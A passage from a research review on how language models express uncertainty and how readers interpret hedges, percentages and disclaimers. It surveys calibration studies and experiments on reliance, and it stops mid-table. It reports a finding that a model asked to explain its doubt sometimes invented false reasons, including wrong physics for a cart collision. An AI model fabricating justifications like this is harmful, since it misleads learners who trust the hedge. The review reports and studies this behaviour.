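In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that a model repeated in every sample from those that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models and two sets of questions.

| Estimate | Errors that varied | Errors repeated in every sample |
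|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy did worst on the repeated errors, often worse than a coin toss. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected errors that didn't vary, while some correct answers do vary and so look more doubtful. The fall in the other rows is more informative because it suggests that repeated errors resemble correct answers even in the model's activations.

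Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied than smaller ones did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. The models date from 2024, so the numbers may have changed. If the pattern still holds, a growing share of the errors that remain as models improve will be the kind that is hardest to flag.

A second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Popular misconceptions could be an exception, because two models trained on much the same text may well share them. Tan and colleagues did not test these separately.

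Even on ordinary factual questions, a model's confidence estimates separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results, many of them on older models, and finds that AUROC, a measure of this separation, mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper also simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 it has to withhold about 28%, and the share drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

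When an explanation flags doubtful statements instead of withholding them, a weak uncertainty estimate causes it to flag correct statements too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined models that placed pieces in a task shared with a human partner. The models' uncertainty predicted wrong placements with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66. Hedging whenever uncertainty was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but would also have flagged 41% to 48% of the right ones.

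### Scoring a long explanation claim by claim

Most of these results concern short answers to single questions. For a long explanation, a developer can split the text into sentences or smaller claims, generate several new explanations of the same topic, and compare each claim with all of them.

Papers turn these comparisons into a score in different ways. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) scores each sentence as 1 minus the share of fresh responses that contradict it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts the fresh responses into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of the three shares. Four possible results from ten fresh explanations show that the two rules can disagree sharply.

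| Ten fresh explanations | Confidence from contradictions | Entropy (0 = no doubt, 1.10 = most doubt) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 support, 5 contradict | 50% | 0.69 |
| 4 support, 6 don't mention it | 100% | 0.67 |
| None mention it | 100% | 0 |
| All contradict it | 0% | 0 |

When every other explanation contradicts a claim, the entropy rule treats the claim as free of doubt, because all ten comparisons give the same result. Both rules pass a claim that no other explanation mentions, so they could easily miss an invented detail, such as a false date for the first use of confidence intervals.

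Splitting the text also introduces errors. Sentence 3 in the confidence-interval example begins with "This means", which refers back to sentence 2. Without sentence 2, readers can't tell that the range is a confidence interval, and the statement would be correct for a Bayesian credible interval. Sentence 2 gives 168 cm to 172 cm as an example of what someone "might get". If the splitting program drops "might", the sentence becomes a factual claim about a particular town. Other explanations with different made-up numbers will then seem to contradict it, and the beginner will see a warning on a harmless illustration.

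A sentence can also contain two claims. In "A larger sample gives a narrower interval and removes bias," only the first claim is right, and a single score for the sentence would not show that. Splitting the text more finely avoids this problem but makes it easier to lose the context. Matching claims across explanations is also difficult. Liu and Cohan point out that an earlier method assumed every sampled response would make the same number of assertions in the same order.

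Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, faced these problems with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning whose steps have no clear boundaries and depend on one another. They kept the text before a step fixed, sampled ten continuations from that point, and measured how many were consistent with the original step. This preserves the context, but also any earlier mistake. If sentence 3 is wrong, a conclusion that follows logically from it might still appear in all ten continuations and receive full confidence.

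### Faithful uncertainty

An estimate of a model's confidence helps a reader only if the model's wording reflects it. Faithful uncertainty means that the doubt in a model's wording matches the confidence measured inside the model or across its repeated answers. For Yona and colleagues, "I am confident" should indicate that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that this goal is more achievable than flagging every error because it requires information only about the model, not about the world.

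The usual measure compares two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, $D$, is how certain the wording sounds, normally as rated by another language model that follows examples based on human judgments. Confidence, $C$, comes from one of the estimates above. The faithfulness of a statement is

$$F=1-|D-C|.$$

In the sampling example, six of the ten answers were "four times as large", so $C=0.6$. If a rater gives "it's probably four times as large" a decisiveness of 0.7, the statement's faithfulness is 0.9. The same claim without "probably" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6.

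A simple average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that is usually confident and never hedges. Researchers therefore use a score called cMFG, which groups answers by confidence and gives each group equal weight. If confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, a model that never hedges scores 0.5 and a perfectly faithful one scores 1. But a model that gives every statement a decisiveness of 0.5 scores 0.75, even though its hedges carry no information. A middling cMFG score is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges more when it is less confident.

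A faithful statement can also be false. If a model repeats sentence 3 in all ten samples and states it without hedging, then $C=1$, $D=1$ and $F=1$, even if the sentence is false. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can remove them.

### Whether hedges match measured confidence

Gani and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. Scores were generally between 0.64 and 0.78 on a version of cMFG adapted to the range of confidence each model uses. Across individual steps, decisiveness correlated at 0.45 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.16 with confidence from repeated sampling. The same text can therefore look fairly faithful or hardly faithful, depending on how confidence is estimated.

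Training a model to reason made it sound more cautious but did not lower its confidence by internal measures. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, while confidence based on its internal states rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Much of the added hesitation was therefore probably stylistic.

Liu and Cohan tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if differently from people. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain, and measured the average confidence behind each phrase on 11 sets of questions. The averages for different phrases were close together and shifted from one subject to another. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across subjects, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without unhedged sentences, the rank correlation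 fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader who learned what "probably" meant in a model's history lessons could not safely assume it meant the same in statistics lessons.

Hedges can match accuracy more closely in a system designed for the purpose. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes one that combines a model's own knowledge with retrieved documents and marks what comes from the model with phrases such as "as far as I know". With a Qwen model, these statements were right 79.9% of the time when worded confidently, 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of the answers had no such wording, and only 58.7% of those were right.

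*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) offers some evidence that language models' hedging can be merely stylistic. In 225 argumentative texts, "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without identifying what is in doubt, was twice as dense in the models' essays as in those by people. However, the prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged this kind of hedging.

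### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

The clearest recent evidence on unprompted hedging comes from *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026). The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan before they scored any answers. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a complete version and a vague one. For example, the vague version of a question about Geronimo's tribe was "Of which tribe was this chief?"

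The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the wording separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. If the same rates applied to a lesson with 10 wrong statements in 100, the models would hedge two or three of the wrong statements and ten of the correct ones, so only about one hedge in five would mark an error.

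On vague questions, the models' wording revealed little about when they were guessing. About a third of the responses were requests for clarification or refusals to answer. Of the remaining answers, 52.0% were wrong. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to vague questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to vague questions mentioned the missing context or an assumption about it.

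Several features of the study limit what it can show about current chatbots. Reasoning was off for the two Gemma models and at its lowest setting for the others, and the researchers tested no proprietary models. They told the models to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen questions were multiple-choice items missing their options. The two raters agreed poorly on hedging at first and had to score it again. The study compared hedges with correctness, not with the models' internal confidence, so it can't show whether the models stated their guesses more firmly than that confidence justified.

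### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may partly measure something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, in a step the first prompt had not mentioned, each model saw its answer again and either gave it to a fictitious user or replaced it with "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and rating format, the confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

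Such a gap could arise even if the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, however often they were wrong about the facts. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models without reasoning by removing the part of their ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the models' choices (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). This is good evidence that ratings also reflect a separate readiness to commit to an answer, provided that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether the answer is correct.

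Activations gave a similar result. A probe on Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after it answered, before the second prompt, had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer, compared with 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Shifting the activations in a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

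The gap was about as large in reasoning models. But in those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, so developers still have reason to use it. However, a high rating on sentence 3 might only show that the model would give the same explanation to the next learner.

### Results on stronger models

Larger models and models that reason more generally state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.117 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting, against 0.141 for GPT-5 at its low setting. Newer models were not always better, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

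A model can have a good average calibration error but be poorly calibrated at particular levels of confidence. On mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.12 for GPT-5.2. The error was only 0.008 at the highest level of confidence but reached 0.5 at another. Reasoning can also worsen calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

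The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% but was right only 84.3% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89.3% and was right 97.1% of the time. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

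Published tests of the newest models mostly measure whether a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions from professional fields. Of the questions a model fails to get right, it reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. This share is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answers 22% of all questions wrongly, or about 70% of those it fails to get right. Recent models from leading companies therefore differ widely in how readily they guess. A low rate is useful to a beginner, but it doesn't show whether a model would hedge the right sentences when it does give an explanation.

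## How people read verbal and numeric confidence

Hedging the right sentences helps only if readers can tell from the hedge roughly how confident the model is. Suppose a chatbot is 70% confident in a statement about confidence intervals and calls it "likely" to be right. One beginner may treat the statement as nearly certain and another as little better than a guess. Psychologists have studied such misunderstandings since the 1960s, mostly with medical risks and forecasts.

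### How much people differ over probability words

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how members of the public interpret probability words in health information. The average interpretations of these words fall in a sensible order, but individual answers for different words overlap almost completely.

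| Word | Average reading | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 10–100% |
| Probable | 70% | 20–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20–100% |

The individual ranges come from only four studies and reflect the most unusual answers, so typical disagreement is smaller. But even the averages can be far from what a writer means. European Commission guidelines for medicine leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, at least a hundred times lower than the average reading.

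Expert bodies don't agree on what "likely" means either. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66% to 100% in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, but 60% to 90% in NATO's intelligence doctrine. The US intelligence standard defines it as 55% to 80%.

Each person seems to use a word fairly consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who always takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who always takes it to mean at least 75%. A learner might therefore adjust to one chatbot's vocabulary over time, if the chatbot used its words consistently. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's phrases shifts between subjects, which suggests that current chatbots often don't use them consistently.

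Context also changes how people interpret a word. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People read it as a higher probability when a doctor warned of deafness than when a doctor warned of insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common, probably because they allow for the tendency to soften bad news. Speakers also hedge to be polite or avoid blame, and Thaler, Toma and Wang found in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (2024) that they choose vague words to persuade. A student who reads "that might not be quite right" from a chatbot could easily misjudge whether it is expressing doubt or being tactful.

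These studies mostly concern events that may or may not happen, such as side effects or floods. When a chatbot explains something already settled, such as what a confidence interval means, "likely" can only describe how far to rely on the chatbot. So research on forecasts is an imperfect guide to how beginners read "likely" in such an explanation.

### Putting numbers next to words

The best-known attempts to reduce this confusion concern climate reports. The IPCC defines each of its probability words with a range, such as over 90% for "very likely", and prints the definitions in a table. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey that tested this system, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group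 could consult the table, while the other saw the range beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numeric ranges beside the words brought the estimates closer to the IPCC's definitions, made the words easier to tell apart and reduced the differences between languages, but the improvement was modest. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found that average consistency with the definitions was 40% with the ranges and 27% with the table.

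Part of the problem may be that the definitions overlap. The IPCC's "likely" covers anything above 66%, including a 95% chance, which most people would call "very likely". Budescu's team proposes ranges that don't overlap and that follow everyday usage. The team derived them from American answers and checked them against British and Australian ones. Readers' estimates matched the new ranges about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

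Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the US intelligence standard, whose ranges don't overlap. Participants read statements from intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probabilities that the authors could have meant. The researchers then compared each person's range with the official one:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{width of the part that both ranges share}}{\text{distance from the lowest end to the highest end}}.$$

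If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the standard range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they span together, so the overlap is 53%.

The average overlap was 32% when people saw only words and 66% when the range followed the word in brackets. It was only 39% with a link to a table and 40% with a box that appeared when the mouse pointer was over the word. Only about half the people in these last two groups used the feature. Chatbot designers who keep the screen tidy by putting the meaning of a confidence label behind an icon or a "learn more" link may find that many users never see it.

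In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people and found that numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement between senders and receivers than words alone. Both formats also helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones. In their preprint, they also report that adding words to numbers had no advantage over using numbers alone.

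Adding numbers to verbal descriptions of risk can make people's estimates much more accurate. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports that people who saw only words overestimated risks and made less accurate estimates than people who saw words and numbers. Format accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy between people that remained after setting aside the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.34).

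But it is not surprising that people can report a number more accurately after seeing it. These experiments test whether a reader recovers the probability the writer intended, not whether the reader believes it or knows what to do about it.

### What readers infer from a chatbot's explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers can judge a chatbot's accuracy from its wording. In the main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they took from token probabilities and didn't show to participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

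The main measure of calibration was expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bands more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, $N$ is the total number, and the other two terms are the band's average confidence and accuracy. The researchers measured discrimination with AUROC.

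| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| The model's | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers', with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | |
| The model's | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers', with ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
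| Readers', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions exaggerates how much. The researchers picked questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly, which made the share of hard questions much higher than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they started with but only 63% of the ones they used. A reader who correctly believed the model was usually right about 85% of the time would have looked badly overconfident.

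The next group of participants saw explanations that expressed the model's confidence as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' estimates rose strongly with the confidence expressed. The explanations also varied in length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. Across the three models, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging which answers were correct. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version. A beginner can therefore trust an explanation more simply because it is longer.

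Participants in the study saw phrases unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the responses where the two happened to match. No participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. By this calculation, matched wording closed about 65% of the AUROC gap between readers and GPT-3.5, 51% for GPT-4o mini and 35% for PaLM 2.

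These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same responses they used to calculate the figures. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, and their calibration error was 0.203 instead of 0.150. Both are still better than with ordinary explanations, but a more realistic estimate of the AUROC gain is about 0.06, at least for that model.

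Wording that matches a model's confidence also passes on any mistakes in that confidence. The models in this study are old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that newer models were still overconfident on average. A beginner who correctly interprets an overconfident model's "I am sure" will be overconfident too.

When the researchers told the model to explain why it was not sure, it sometimes invented reasons. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together, so they must have the same velocity afterwards. GPT-3.5 had chosen this correct answer, but its hedged explanation suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, and a shorter version ended by naming a different option as correct. A novice could learn false physics from a hedge like this. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the model rewrite its original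 explanation in a less certain tone. The rewritten version of the cart example kept the reasoning intact, and across the experiment readers' judgments improved about as much as they had with the earlier hedges. A model can evidently express doubt about an answer without adding new and possibly false arguments against it.

### Labels, percentages and sources

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of how people read such signals. It included interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. All participants were in the United States and already used AI chatbots.

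The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at designs for a chatbot that answered a question about a medicine's side effects. All wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

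A beginner would act differently depending on which of these meanings they assumed. Suppose a chatbot puts "80% confident" below the five sentences about confidence intervals. Someone who takes this as the share of the explanation that is accurate will expect one wrong sentence and may look for it. Someone who takes it as the probability that the whole explanation is right will expect four out of five such explanations to contain no errors. Someone who takes it as proof that the explanation was checked has no reason to look for errors.

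Most people in the survey thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health (79%), law (77%), money (72%) or everyday questions (59%). Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways people checked an answer. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment's results.

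In the experiment, each person studied a screenshot of one conversation for at least 30 seconds. It concerned the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong physics answer, for instance, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Below the answer was one of the following, or nothing:

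- a label that indicated high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons, with wording in the answer that suggested high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again. The table gives the main differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

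| Higher-rated group against lower-rated group | What people rated | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer against wrong answer | Accuracy | 0.16 |
| Right answer against wrong answer | Trust | 0.08 |
| Label against percentage | Trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons against percentage | Trust | 0.16 |
| Sources with confidence wording against bubble | Whether they had enough information to judge the answer | 0.14 |
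| Source icons against bubble | Overall impression | 0.20 |
| Gardening against medicine | Trust | 0.25 |
| Right against wrong, after people learned which it was | Trust | 1.94 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the difference in perceived accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for ordinary explanations.

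The type of signal had very little influence on perceived accuracy (partial eta squared = 0.002) or trust (0.003), and many ratings were no different from those of people who saw no signal. The level of confidence the signal conveyed mattered slightly more. On a five-point scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62.

The researchers paired high and low confidence equally often with right and wrong answers, so the experiment measures how strongly people react to a signal but can't show whether an accurate signal would help them. Some of the low-confidence wording was also implausible. Readers of the physics version saw a warning that there "may be disagreement in the math world" about a basic law of motion, so some may have ignored it.

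Medical answers received lower ratings for trust and accuracy than the other two topics, whatever signal accompanied them. The researchers suggest that people rely more on intuition when the stakes are high. But each topic had only one question, and both versions of the medical answer told the reader to consult a healthcare professional, while the gardening answers ended cheerfully. The advice to see a professional signals caution, so some of the scepticism may be a reaction to the text. They also suggest that confidence signals worked less well for medicine, but the evidence is weak because the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

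Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of signal no longer had a detectable effect on trust or overall impressions. This suggests that a well-designed signal won't protect a chatbot's reputation after a mistake. The signal may still help beginners who study alone, because they usually never find out whether an answer was correct.

Trust also fell further on average after a high-confidence signal than after a low-confidence one (0.57 points versus 0.41). The researchers take the harsher reaction to confident errors as a reason to prefer cautious signals. However, people who saw high confidence may have had more trust to lose.

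### Words or numbers

Numbers are clearly more precise than words, because "70%" means the same quantity to everyone who understands percentages and "likely" doesn't. But Warren and colleagues found in interviews that a number can still leave readers unsure what it is 70% of. A chatbot could avoid much of this ambiguity with a full sentence, such as "about 7 in 10 statements that I mark this way turn out to be right". That sentence would have to be true, which it wouldn't be for many current models.

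Words are easier to write and more natural in conversation. Speakers tend to prefer them, but their audiences often want numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 groups, most people preferred numbers for health risks, either alone or with words. But those preferences are a poor guide to a design's effect. Most of Warren's interviewees liked percentages, yet percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment. Lower trust may be desirable if a chatbot is often wrong.

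*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. The recommendation may be more useful to a beginner, who can learn what to do from "I'm not sure about this sentence, so look it up" but not from "60%".

The usual objection to numbers is that they suggest more exactness than the writer has, and Budescu reports that people avoid precise figures for this reason. Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners take 65% as an approximation but 52% as a precise figure, so rounding helps. A range such as "60% to 70%" makes the imprecision even clearer. A chatbot that reports "73.4% confident" based on ten repeated answers would be misleading, since ten answers can only produce multiples of 10%.

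Vague statements of uncertainty can also reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that a figure seemed less trustworthy when it came with a general statement that it was uncertain than when it came with a numeric range. A remark such as "there is some uncertainty here" therefore makes a claim seem less trustworthy without indicating how likely it is to be wrong.

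People who are weak in arithmetic may misread numbers, but words don't necessarily serve them better. In Wintle's experiment, people with better numerical skills interpreted the probability words more in line with the official ranges (a correlation of 0.25). Part of this correlation could come from the test, which asked everybody to answer in numbers. Andreadis and colleagues could draw no conclusion about numeracy because too few of the studies they reviewed reported it. Words with a rounded number or range beside them seem the safest choice for a mixed audience. Mandel and Irwin's results suggest the words add no precision, but the words may help readers who are uncomfortable with percentages.

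Language models are also unreliable at choosing the right word for a number. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and had them choose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase each time they saw the same prediction, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. They did even worse when describing how certain a prediction was. Giving them the exact figures didn't solve the problem. A fixed table that converts numbers into words would avoid this error, though not any error in the numbers.

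### From beliefs to decisions

A signal can change what a reader believes without changing what the reader does. Suppose that a check always settles whether a statement is true. Let $p$ be the reader's estimate of the probability that the statement is right, $L$ the harm from believing it if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L>c.$$

If believing a false statement is five times as bad as having to check one, the reader should check any statement they think is less than 80% likely to be true. A signal that lowers their estimate from 82% to 78% changes that decision, but a larger drop from 99% to 90% doesn't. The choice of words can change it too. If the chatbot is 70% confident and writes "likely", a reader who takes that to mean 72% will check the statement and one who takes it to mean 85% won't.

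Warren and colleagues measured only perceptions, so we can't tell from their small effects how many people would have checked or rejected an answer. They note that the effects may have been small partly because participants had nothing to decide. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that did measure reliance and found it depended heavily on how a model phrased its doubt.

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to answer the multiple-choice questions. Matching a model's wording to its confidence improved participants' estimates of its accuracy but not the accuracy of their own answers. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right on 51% of questions, about the same as the model's 52%. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model would have been right 39% of the time.

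One would expect this from novices. When warned that option A is doubtful, they still don't know whether B, C or D is correct, and A may still be the best guess. The participants could use only their own knowledge and the model's response. With a textbook, they could have looked up the answers they doubted.

Signals can also change behaviour in unhelpful ways. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks at several levels of detail in a large experiment. Marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. A single mark for the AI's whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marks on relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they assumed the answer had already been checked.

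## What hedges, disclaimers and highlighting do to reliance

A designer who knows which statement is doubtful still has to choose how to show it. The table shows five ways to attach a warning to the five earlier sentences about confidence intervals, of which only sentence 3 is wrong.

| Form | What the learner sees |
|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | All five sentences as before, then "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
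| Hedge on every sentence | "I think a confidence interval is a range that estimates an unknown figure. For a town's mean height, I believe you might get 168 cm to 172 cm. This probably means there is a 95% probability that the true mean lies in that range. A larger sample seems to give a narrower interval. A 99% interval would, I think, be wider." |
| Hedge on the wrong sentence | Sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5 as before. Sentence 3 becomes "I'm not sure, but I think this means there is a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 168 cm and 172 cm." |
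| Highlight | All five sentences as before, with sentence 3 on a coloured background |
| Hedge that names the doubt and a check | Sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5 as before. After sentence 3 comes "I'm not sure whether the 95% describes this one interval or the method that produced it. To check, see what a statistics textbook says about drawing many samples." |

Randomised experiments have tested blanket disclaimers, hedges on particular answers and highlights, but the hedges and highlights did not single out the errors. The nearest evidence on hedging every sentence comes from a word game. A study of 18 people provides the nearest evidence on hedges that say what is in doubt and how to check it. None of these experiments used an introductory lesson or compared all five forms.

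### Hedged answers to medical questions

The most detailed evidence on hedges comes from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer and that a quick web search doesn't settle. Participants could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

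The AI never hedged for one of these three groups. For the other two, it hedged a random half of its answers, using first-person hedges for one group (e.g. "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal hedges for the other (e.g. "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The answers were otherwise identical.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people whose AI didn't hedge. They also answered more questions correctly (72.8% against 63.9%). With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, neither significantly different from the figures without hedges. People who had no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%. They nearly always searched the internet, whereas people with an unhedged AI seldom did.

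Average accuracy doesn't show whether hedges helped people when the AI was wrong or harmed them when it was right, so Kim and colleagues analysed the two cases separately. Because the questions were yes-or-no, every mistake a participant made meant either accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance).

| Group and type of answer | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
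|---|---|---|
| AI that never hedged | 67.0% | 11.5% |
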